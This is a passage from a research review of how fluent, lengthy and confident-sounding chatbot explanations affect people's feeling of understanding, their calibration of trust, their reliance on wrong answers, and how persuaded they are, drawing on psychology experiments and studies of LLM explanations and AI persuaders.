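*Useless but Safe?* (Zheng, Morgan and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. They simulated conversations of 4 to 12 turns in which a user asks something that sounds harmful but has an innocent purpose. For each question, they listed the information the user needed, 18 items on average, and checked every reply from 14 models against the list. The first reply covered 10.5 to 37.6 percent of the list, depending on the model. Over the whole conversation, coverage reached 37.0 to 75.2 percent when the simulated users explained their purpose, but only 15.3 to 49.6 percent when they did not. So later replies added new content, and they added more when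 the user had supplied something new. But Zheng and colleagues also found that models sometimes recycled their earlier replies.

These totals don't show how much each turn added, and a fixed checklist measures the later turns poorly. Once a model has covered 14 of the 18 items, its later replies can earn credit for only four more, even if they contain useful facts that are not on the list. Some of the simulated users' messages were also just "I see, okay" or a remark about needing time to think, which gave the model little reason to add anything.

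*Discourse Diversity in Multi-Turn Empathic Dialogue* (Zhan, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tracks the ten tactics through longer supportive conversations. When a model used a tactic in one turn, the probability that it used the same tactic in the next was between 0.50 and 0.56, compared with 0.27 for people. The models were old (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2), and the study measured repetition of kinds of content rather than particular facts. An assistant that suggests a walk in one turn and a call to a friend in the next has repeated the tactic of giving advice, even though the advice is new.

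In the same study, consecutive turns from models shared about 10 percent of their word pairs, compared with 2 percent for people. But on a measure of similarity in meaning, the models' turns were no more alike than people's. So the models repeated their phrasing and tactics more than people did, without clearly repeating more content.

The repetition seems avoidable. Zhan and colleagues trained two small models to vary their tactics from turn to turn while keeping their replies empathic. The larger model repeated tactics 26 percent less, and an LLM judge rated both models' replies as about 25 percent more empathic than before.

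Replies can also grow longer without becoming more useful. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) examined tasks such as writing code when the user had not yet given all the requirements. Models made assumptions about the missing requirements and built on their earlier attempts, so their answers kept getting longer. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) argues that models rely too much on their own previous replies, which carries errors and stylistic habits from one turn to the next.

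People may add more new material to a shared conversation than models do, at least in fiction. In *Alignment, Exploration, and Novelty in Human-AI Interaction*, Fundal, Rambøll and Olsen (2025) had museum visitors in Denmark write stories by taking turns with a language model, over 3,230 exchanges in total. They used another language model to measure how surprising each passage was, given the story so far, and found the visitors' passages more surprising on average. However, the difference may arise partly because language models can more easily predict text written by other language models, and a surprising passage in a story doesn't necessarily contain useful information.

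A more direct test would count the new, correct claims in each successive reply in real conversations. The score from He and colleagues could do part of this, since it gives every turn its own total. But they used it to compare whole conversations, not early turns with late ones, and researchers would first have to change it so that restating the user's messages earns no credit.

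## Easy reading and the feeling of insight: the psychology experiments

When a chatbot restates someone's theory in clearer language, the person may take the clarity as a sign that the theory is good. Psychologists' general explanation for such mistakes is that when people judge things they can't easily check, they rely on how easy the text feels to read, even though they can't tell from that feeling why it is easy. They may take the same ease as evidence that a statement is true or that they have understood it, depending on which question they are asking. According to *Relative Processing Fluency* (Wänke and Hansen, 2015), ease affects many kinds of judgment, including how much people like something and how true it seems.

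### Clear print and truth

Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz tested this in 1999 by changing only the color of the text. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, 229 undergraduates judged 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B". Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stood out against the white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. The students judged statements true more often when the color was easy to read.

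The effect was small, with a Cohen's *d* of 0.13. This measure of effect size is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.13 means that a random score from the higher group exceeds one from the lower group about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. With a *d* of 0.5, the figure is 64 percent. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* notes that several studies have found the same effect of color contrast.

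Repetition has a larger effect. A 2010 meta-analysis by Dechêne and colleagues, covering 70 studies, found an effect size of 0.49. This may matter when a chatbot restates a user's doubtful theory, because the user has then met the same claim twice. But researchers usually supply the statements in repetition experiments, so it is only a guess that people's own claims gain credibility in the same way.

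### Sudden ease and the "aha" moment

In *Gaining Insight Into the “Aha” Experience* (2010), Topolinski and Reber proposed that sudden ease may feel like insight. They start from the observation that an “aha” experience is sudden and pleasant, the solution seems easy, and the person feels sure of being right. In their account, the sudden appearance of a solution makes thinking unexpectedly easy, and this gain in fluency produces both the pleasure and the confidence. They also tested the idea by showing people a problem, such as an anagram, and then varying how long they waited to see a solution. People were more inclined to judge a solution true when it came sooner.

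An "aha" moment can also make an unrelated claim seem truer. In *The dark side of Eureka*, Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020) had 300 people judge factual statements accompanied by anagrams. People rated statements as truer after solving the anagram, even when the statements were false. The effect was strongest when they reported an "aha" moment (*d* = 0.63).

A later, larger study, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used 15 claims that nobody can prove or disprove. One group saw, for example, "Free will is a powerful ____" with the letters "oinliusl" below it, and had 15 seconds to work out the missing word. They then read the complete sentence, ending in "illusion", and rated its truth from 1 to 12. Another group just read and rated the complete sentences. The researchers recruited 1,500 people, then another 1,500 to see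 whether the results would repeat.

| Average truth rating (1–12) | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sentence, no anagram | 5.75 | 6.22 |
| Sentence with anagram | 6.62 | 6.81 |
| Anagram without "aha" moment | 6.35 | 6.52 |
| Anagram with "aha" moment | 7.21 | 7.34 |

The comparison between the groups is flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved no anagrams or never had an "aha" moment. This left 443 people in the first sample's anagram group and 807 in the other, and the people who remained may have differed in other ways. A second experiment, with 1,564 recruits, made the tasks more alike and lost similar numbers from each group. Truth ratings averaged 6.94 when people solved the anagram as part of the sentence, but 5.98 when they solved it first and waited ten seconds before seeing the sentence. The lower rating was about the same as in groups that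 rated the sentences before solving any anagrams. So insight seems to raise the truth rating of a claim only if the claim is present at that moment.

These results don't settle whether fluency is the cause. Laukkonen and colleagues argue that it can't be the whole explanation, because "aha" moments raised ratings even among correctly solved anagrams, and because a scrambled word should make a sentence harder to read, not easier. The second argument works against a theory about ease in general, but less well against Topolinski and Reber's theory, which depends on a sudden change from difficulty to ease. People also reported their "aha" moments after rating the sentence, so finding it convincing could have affected what they reported.

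The feeling of insight is still some evidence that an answer is correct. In the same experiments, people were more likely to have solved the anagram correctly when they had an "aha" moment. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* describes how researchers induced "aha" moments for wrong answers, using anagrams that looked like words related to what people had just been reading. These false insights felt weaker than true ones, but a person who has only a false insight can't compare it with a true one.

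### Explanations that only restate the result

In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues tested whether people notice when an explanation only repeats what it is supposed to explain. They described findings from psychology, such as the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. A good explanation was that people have trouble switching to someone else's point of view. A bad one only restated the finding by saying that people make more mistakes when judging what others know. Some readers also saw a sentence attributing the effect to brain circuits in the frontal lobe, which added nothing to either explanation.

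The 81 novices, 22 neuroscience students and 48 experts all preferred the good explanations on average. But novices and students rated the bad explanations higher when they included the brain sentence. The sentence didn't raise the experts' ratings, and they found good explanations less satisfying with it than without it.

The effect has held up fairly well. *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) cites a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found a mild but highly reliable effect among laypeople. The paper's own results were mixed. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 German science students each rated one explanation of the curse of knowledge from −2 to 2.

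| Explanation | Without brain sentence | With brain sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| Restates the finding | −0.04 | 0.07 |

The brain sentence barely raised ratings of the bad explanation and clearly lowered ratings of the good one. But this was a single example, and students' ratings varied a lot from year to year. In the researchers' online experiment, 430 people each rated explanations of up to four findings from a set of 18, on a scale from −3 to 3. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings among people with less expertise, and the effect shrank as expertise grew. This is a concern for AI assistants because people often ask them about unfamiliar subjects.

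The gap between good and bad explanations was also small, at 0.89 against 0.20, and even some experts gave restatements 2 or 3 points. Väth and colleagues found this striking, since the "bad" explanations did not explain anything. A novelty score such as NovAScore would give the restatement a low rating but could rate the brain sentence too highly, because that sentence makes a new claim, which may be true but doesn't help to answer the question.

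Ease of reading doesn't obviously explain the effect here, since mentioning brain circuitry hardly makes a sentence easier to read. People may like explanations that appeal to something more basic, or they may defer to the prestige of neuroscience. Length could also contribute. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, 322 people found longer explanations more satisfying, though Väth and colleagues cite several studies in which length alone did not explain the effect.

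### Nonsense that sounds deep

For *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (2015), Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues used websites that randomly string fashionable words into grammatical sentences with no clear meaning, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena". In their first study, 279 students rated ten such sentences from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average rating was 2.6, and about a quarter of the students gave an average above 3.

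In a later study, 114 people recruited online gave a rating of 2.72 to nonsense sentences mixed with some vague posts by the author Deepak Chopra, 3.05 to motivational quotations, and 1.44 to plain statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". They rated the quotations only a third of a point above the nonsense, and rated true statements with a clear meaning far below it.

The method probably inflated the ratings somewhat, because the instructions asked people to think about what each sentence might mean, and four of the five possible answers called it at least somewhat profound. Still, other studies have found the same basic result. *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio, Trump and Conservatism* reports an average of 2.66 for the same ten sentences. Swedish participants in *Bullshit-sensitivity predicts prosocial behavior*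 were less impressed by similar sentences. They rated one about hidden meaning and abstract beauty 2.62 on a scale that went up to 6.

Pennycook and colleagues attribute their results to vagueness rather than ease of reading, combined with people's tendency to assume that a statement means something and their failure to notice when it calls for skepticism. People who did better on a set of reasoning problems rated the nonsense lower (a correlation of −0.33), but they did not rate the motivational quotations reliably lower. So the better reasoners seem to have recognized the nonsense rather than disliked grand statements in general.

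But difficult wording does not always impress readers. In experiments published in 2006, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer found that needlessly complex words made an author seem less intelligent. This seems to conflict with the nonsense results, but it fits the fluency mechanism well, because long words make the text harder to read and readers hold the difficulty against the author. Väth and colleagues likewise conclude from research on science communication that plain information works better than pompous language. Readers may mistake obscurity for depth when they have been told to look for depth, but see it as bad writing when they just want to know what the author means. By the same reasoning, an assistant that writes plainly should seem more intelligent than one that says the same things pompously.

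### Smooth lectures and the sense of learning

None of these experiments tested whether people had learned anything, but research on lectures has. BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) describes an experiment by the psychologist Shana Carpenter and colleagues, in which students watched a short science lecture on video. Some saw a fluent delivery and others a fumbling one. Those who saw the fluent version thought they had learned more and rated the instructor as better prepared and more effective, but they did not remember significantly more. In a second experiment, students could study the script afterwards. Those who had seen the fluent version did not spend significantly less time on it, so their false confidence did not clearly change how they studied.

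BPS Research Digest points out that a fumbling style might do more harm in a real course, where bored students can stop listening or skip class. Later work has extended the finding beyond short clips. Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that fluent delivery in an online setting did not affect learning but could bias students' views of how much they had learned. The title of a paper by Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues states the same result: *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*.

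Deslauriers et al. (2019) randomly assigned students in large introductory physics courses to active classes or to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors, with the same content and handouts. The students in active classes learned more but felt that they had learned less. This is closer to choosing an assistant, since a person who relied on the feeling of having learned would choose the worse teaching method. The experiment doesn't test fluency alone, though, because the two groups did different things in class.

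### Perceived and measured understanding with a chatbot

*Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) compared four versions of a chatbot, all based on Llama 4 Maverick. The study randomly assigned each of its 85 participants (73 students and 12 recent graduates from several European countries) to one version. The standard version gave a single comprehensive answer. The second asked users to explain in their own words what they had understood, and corrected them. The third added counterarguments and questions about plausible alternatives. The fourth gave hints and showed the solution only if the user pressed a button.

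Participants spent 6 to 8 minutes learning about an academic concept and 10 to 15 minutes on a logic puzzle about weighing coins. After each task, they rated their understanding from 1 to 5 and answered an open question, which a researcher graded with a fixed marking scheme.

On the concept task, users of the standard chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 out of 5, but their average grade was 1.90 out of 3. The group that had to explain the concept back rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but earned a higher average grade, 2.36. On the puzzle, the standard group again had the lowest average grade, at 1.40 out of 4.

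Most of these differences could be due to chance. Each group had about 21 people, and the differences in concept grades were not statistically significant. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only significant gain in grades was on the puzzle, where the group with guided hints scored much higher than the standard group (*d* = 1.14). The paper also gives no clear test of whether the groups rated their own understanding differently. The evidence that guided hints helped people with the puzzle is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that the standard chatbot made people overconfident is weaker.

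The experiment doesn't isolate fluency either. The standard chatbot's answers were longer than the other versions', which were usually limited to one or two paragraphs, and one user complained of "too many details". Only the other versions offered quizzes and summaries, and some of them made users do part of the thinking. No group worked without a chatbot, so the low grades don't show that the standard chatbot was worse than no chatbot.

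To isolate the effect of fluency, researchers could give two groups the same claims from the same model, worded smoothly for one group and clumsily for the other. Both groups would then rate how much they had learned and take a test on the claims. If smooth wording raised the ratings but not the test scores, the result would match the lecture experiments.

### When every response is fluent

There is some reason to judge a text by how well it reads. Writing a clear explanation of why a shop's sales fell takes some effort, and a person who doesn't understand the subject will often write a muddled one. *Reversing the Truth Effect* argues that people treat ease as a sign of truth because they have learned from experience that the two tend to go together.

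How much the cue is worth depends on how much more often good answers are fluent than bad ones. Suppose half of the answers that people write to a question are correct, and that 80 percent of the correct answers are fluent, compared with 40 percent of the wrong ones. A fluent answer is then correct with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.67$$

so a reader who notices the fluency has good reason to raise their confidence from 50 to 67 percent. Now suppose an assistant is also right half the time, but 99 percent of its answers are fluent whether they are right or wrong. The same calculation gives 50 percent, and the fluency tells the reader nothing. A reader who still trusts the answer as if a person had written it will be overconfident by 17 percentage points.

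The form of a real assistant's response can still carry some information. Zhang and colleagues found, for example, that models tend to write more when they are unsure of a short answer. But awkward prose, the warning sign readers know best from human writers, is now rare.

People can learn to interpret ease of reading differently. One experiment in *Reversing the Truth Effect* changed the link between ease and truth during a learning phase, and people afterwards judged the easier statements less true. In another, people learned that statements made easy to read by color contrast tended to be false, then applied that lesson to statements that were easy to read because they had seen them before.

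Users of assistants may find this harder to learn, because they often don't discover which fluent claims were wrong. The coffee seller can check Harbour Beans' price in a minute, but may never have a reason to look up the false figure for national coffee sales, which reads just as smoothly.

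## Longer explanations and trust: the experiments of Steyvers and colleagues

The model that wrote the false figure for national coffee sales may have given it a low probability, because language models tend to be less confident in answers that turn out to be wrong. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested how much people learn about a model's confidence from reading its explanations. The study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025).

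The researchers recruited 301 people in the United States. Each person read a model's answers to 40 questions, with an explanation for each, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 from OpenAI and PaLM 2 from Google answered multiple-choice exam questions with four options, on subjects such as physics and world history. A small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

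The researchers also recorded each model's confidence. For exam questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true or false and took the probability it gave to "true". Participants never saw these numbers.

### The calibration gap and the discrimination gap

Confidence is well calibrated if it matches how often the answers are correct. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It assigns 80 percent confidence to five of its answers, and four of those are correct. It assigns 40 percent to the other five, and two of those are correct, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A reader who is 90 percent confident in all ten answers is 30 points too confident, because only six are correct.

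The usual measure is the *expected calibration error*. It sorts *N* estimates into *M* bins of similar confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy, giving fuller bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The model's error in the example is 0 and the reader's is 0.3. The *calibration gap* is the difference between them, also 0.3.

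Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers more confidence than wrong ones. Suppose a model and a reader judge four other answers.

| Answer | Correct? | Model's confidence (%) | Reader's confidence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 90 | 95 |
| B | Yes | 60 | 80 |
| C | No | 70 | 90 |
| D | No | 30 | 85 |

There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The model is more confident in the correct answer in three of the four pairs, so it scores 0.75. The reader is more confident in the correct answer only in the two pairs that include A, and so scores 0.5, no better than guessing. This score is called the AUC, for "area under the curve", and the *discrimination gap* here is 0.25.

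Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. In the ten-question example, a reader who was 60 percent confident in every answer would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell which four were wrong.

### What readers made of ordinary explanations

In the first experiment, 122 people saw explanations that the models wrote without instructions about tone or length. The table also includes the "matched wording" results from a later experiment, described below.

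| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: readers, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| AUC: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| AUC: readers, ordinary explanations | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| AUC: readers, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

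Readers generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. The calibration gap was large for the exam questions but only 0.024 for trivia. The discrimination gap was more consistent, and readers were only slightly better than chance at telling correct answers from wrong ones. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a subject were not reliably better at telling them apart.

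The choice of questions may explain some of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues wanted a range of model confidence, so they included many questions that were hard for the models. GPT-4o got 63 percent of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85 percent of the full set of 5,000. A participant who knew roughly how accurate the model usually is would therefore have been too confident here. This is less of a problem for the discrimination gap, because the models were much better than readers at telling right answers from wrong ones on the same questions.

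### Longer explanations

The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the explanations. Each one began with a statement that the model was not sure, somewhat sure or sure of the answer. Some explanations contained only that statement, which was about 9 words long. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones 64 to 115.

People were more confident in an answer when its explanation was longer. Every version was meant to give the same answer, so the extra words could not make it more likely to be correct. The extra words didn't help readers spot errors either. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement of confidence.

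One question was about a moving cart that hits a stationary cart and sticks to it. The correct answer is that the carts have the same velocity afterward. A long explanation from GPT-3.5 made this point at least four times in different words. It also mentioned conservation of momentum, which determines how fast the joined carts move but is not the reason they move together. Much of the added length was therefore elaboration. But the researchers controlled length only by asking for as few words as possible, so the experiment can't show whether readers responded to the repetition, the extra claims or simply the amount of text.

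*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found no such effect in conversations with an assistant, where the length of the assistant's answers did not predict how much it persuaded people. However, length changed along with how closely the answers fitted the user's situation, so that analysis couldn't isolate the effect of length.

### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

Steyvers and colleagues then asked what would happen if a model's wording reflected its confidence. They reused the ratings from their second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations when the model's confidence was 65 percent or less, "somewhat sure" up to 75 percent, and "sure" above that.

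Both gaps narrowed for all three models, and for trivia the readers' calibration error fell below the model's own. These results somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that worked best on the same ratings they used to measure it. For GPT-3.5, the average improvement across all the cutoffs they tried was a little over half the improvement with the best ones.

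Changing the tone also sometimes changed the content. When GPT-3.5 had to explain briefly why it was unsure about the carts, it ended by naming a different answer as correct. In another experiment, 81 people read ordinary explanations that the models had rewritten to sound more or less sure, and the results were similar.

Matched wording improved participants' judgments about the model but not the accuracy of their own answers. In the exam experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the model. Someone warned that an answer about physics is doubtful still needs to know some physics to find a better one.

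### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers often treat three outcomes as one. *Stated trust* is how far people say they believe an assistant, *reliance* is whether they act on its answer, and *accuracy* is whether their final decision is correct. The coffee seller might say that AI is untrustworthy, yet rely on the false figure for national sales and decide to wait for the market to recover. Her stated trust would be low and her reliance high, and her decision would probably be wrong.

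Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, likewise treat trust as an attitude and reliance as behavior. People don't always rely most on the source they trust most. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes students who said they trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on AI, partly because asking an expert felt socially harder.

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured confidence, reliance and accuracy together. In their main experiment, 308 people answered eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers produced the text with ChatGPT and the search assistant Perplexity.

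| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right (%) | Agreed when Theta was wrong (%) | Confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) | Final answers correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2 | 78.2 | 4.92 | 44.5 |
| With explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 | 5.47 | 47.7 |
| With sources | 73.4 | 68.2 | 5.43 | 52.6 |
| With both | 79.9 | 76.9 | 5.61 | 51.5 |

The last column shows the average for Theta's right and wrong answers. People agreed with wrong answers so often partly because the researchers had picked questions that most people got wrong in a pilot study.

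Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. When Theta gave a wrong answer with no explanation or sources, 65 percent of people wanted to ask one, compared with 28 percent when it gave an explanation. Sources also raised confidence, but they made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, a difference that measuring only confidence would not have shown.

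Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one got the question right 37 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for those who had links but ignored them. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to do so.

People were also less likely to agree with a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself (70 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent when it did not). One such explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make the share about half. The comparison is weaker than the others because only three of the twelve wrong explanations contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planned which ones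 would.

In other experiments too, explanations changed reliance more than they improved decisions. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people GPT-4o's predictions about whether a student would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Adding explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect predictions, but their accuracy did not change significantly, even though they were shown the right answer after every case.

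The effect doesn't always appear. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations did not change people's confidence in their decisions or how much they said they relied on the AI.

### Is medium length best?

Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, directly studied how response length relates to error detection. They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 responses to critical-thinking questions. Eight responses were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had left the reasoning intact but changed the conclusion. They divided the responses, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into three groups by length. The table gives the estimated percentage of correct judgments, with 95 percent confidence intervals.

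| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed response | 25 (13–42) | 54 (36–71) | 31 (17–49) |
| Correct response | 72 (53–85) | 81 (72–88) | 80 (54–93) |

Medium-length responses did best, as the researchers had predicted, but this is weak evidence for an ideal length. The 54 percent result is barely above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The intervals for flawed responses overlap, and each length group contained only two or three flawed responses on average. Friedman and colleagues did not write the same response at three lengths, so the medium ones may have had errors that were easier to spot.

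More strikingly, people missed many errors in responses of every length. Each flawed response reached a conclusion that its own reasoning contradicted. Some participants noticed the contradiction, but people often deferred to the conclusion anyway.

### Explanations that argue both sides

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, compared explanation formats. They showed high school graduates answers to problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

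*False trust* here is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If people accept 74 percent of the correct answers and 58 percent of the wrong ones, and there are equal numbers of each, false trust is 58/(74 + 58), or 44 percent.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted when correct (%) | Accepted when wrong (%) | False trust (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 47.3 | 53.8 |
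| Argument that it is correct | 74.0 | 58.0 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 41.9 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 43.6 | 56.2 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 40.9 | 60.4 |

A reasoning trace is the text that some models generate before giving their answer. These traces came from DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model.

Arguments for and against gave the lowest false trust and tied for the highest accuracy. By Palod and colleagues' own measure, every format reduced false trust compared with a bare answer, and only the one-sided argument made people clearly more likely to accept wrong answers. Their conclusion that the other formats persuade people without informing them is therefore stronger than their results support. Each group had only 25 people, so the drop in accepted wrong answers from 54.2 to 46.9 percent amounts to about seven judgments.

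People also most often rated the one-sided argument as helpful for understanding how the AI reached its answer, although another model had written it afterwards. They did so 83 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for arguments on both sides and 57 percent for the actual trace.

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, found a similar mismatch with GPT-5. Fifty people looked for errors in reasoning presented in six formats. The most popular format presented a plan followed by its execution. With this format, people located 57 percent of the planted errors and wrongly reported errors in 19 percent of the correct traces, compared with 96 percent and 8 percent for plain step-by-step reasoning. Each person judged each format only once in this task, so the percentages are uncertain.

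A small test in *LLM4Trust* (2026) had a more favorable result. Twenty volunteers answered 12 questions with and without a model's explanations. The explanations raised their accuracy by 29 percent and their confidence by 25 percent.

### Newer models and older habits

Newer models have surpassed all the ones in these experiments, including GPT-5, and would get far more of the same questions right. The size of the overestimate that Steyvers and colleagues found is therefore out of date. A reader who is 85 percent confident in every answer is underconfident if 95 percent of the answers are correct.

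Matching an explanation's wording to a model's confidence depends on that confidence being well calibrated, and better models don't necessarily have better-calibrated confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. The study measured stated confidence, whereas Steyvers and colleagues used the models' underlying probabilities.

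The results about readers may last longer. Kim, Friedman and Palod and their colleagues all decided in advance how many answers would be wrong, so they tested how people respond to an error, however rare errors are in practice. Suppose a newer assistant gets 950 of 1,000 answers right and explains all of them. If people accepted wrong answers as often as they did in the study by Kim and colleagues, they would accept about 41 of the 50 errors. Most people would have little reason to become more careful, because the answers would nearly always be right. Training could also make the remaining errors more convincing, which a later section discusses.

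People adjust their trust if they find out when an assistant is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67 percent of the time and the unreliable one 21 percent. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48 percent of the time, and the one that was always right 38 percent. People mostly started out trusting the assistant and stopped only when they saw evidence against it.

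Ordinary use often provides little such evidence. Biswas and Lin studied 368,644 replies that real users wrote after an assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified 29 percent of the replies as asking for support or disputing the answer. About 32 percent of the assistants' responses appealed to research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.3 percent contained a written web address. The logs don't record whether users clicked on links or checked claims elsewhere, so some users who seemed to accept an answer may have verified it first.

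## Number of claims and persuasion: AI against expert human persuaders

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident, but the results couldn't show whether the extra claims or just the extra text had this effect. Persuasion researchers come closer to an answer because they count the claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, with a total of 18,978 text conversations.

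In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and world championship debaters, who prepared in advance and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The AI models had instructions to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in an earlier study.

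AI was more persuasive than every group of people. In the first two experiments, it moved attitudes about 14 points more than the control conversation did and 6 points more than the debaters did.

### Slowing the AI down

The AI replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a version of the AI that had to wait about as long as a debater and write about as little. Models don't reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers reset the limit every day to bring the average into line. If *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* the model's average so far, and *p* the share of conversations already collected, the next target is

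$$\ell = \frac{E - pM}{1-p}$$

For example, if the goal is 51 words and the model has averaged 61 over the first half of the conversations, the target for the rest is 41.

Some debaters also had coaching. A practice tool let them argue against the AI, review their past results, and see what the AI would have written at key moments.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds between messages | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI (points) |
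|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | 0 |

With the limits, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how much they had learned and of the strength of the arguments each fell by nearly 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell less, by 6 or 7 points. The AI also seemed more human.

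Because participants were randomly assigned to a version, this is strong evidence that long, fast replies made the AI more persuasive. But it doesn't show that the claims were the reason, because the limits on length and speed also left fewer words for explaining each point and gave people more time to think of objections between messages.

Hackenburg and colleagues use "claim density" to mean the number of claims in a whole conversation, not the number per word. The limits cut message length by 81 percent and claims by 68 percent, so unless the number of messages changed a lot, the limited AI made more claims per word than the unrestricted one. It was still less persuasive, so people responded to the total number of claims rather than the number per word.

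### Claims, accurate claims and words

The researchers then compared 13 conditions from the first two experiments, each a type of human persuader or a version of the AI. They plotted the average number of claims per conversation against persuasive effect and fitted a straight line, using a logarithmic scale for claims. On this line, each doubling of claims, such as from 10 to 20 or from 20 to 40, adds the same amount of persuasion.

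The usual measure of fit is *R*², the share of the variation in persuasive effect that the line accounts for. It is 1 if every condition lies on the line and 0 if the number of claims accounts for none of the variation. *R*² was 0.89 when the researchers counted all claims and 0.75 when they counted only accurate ones.

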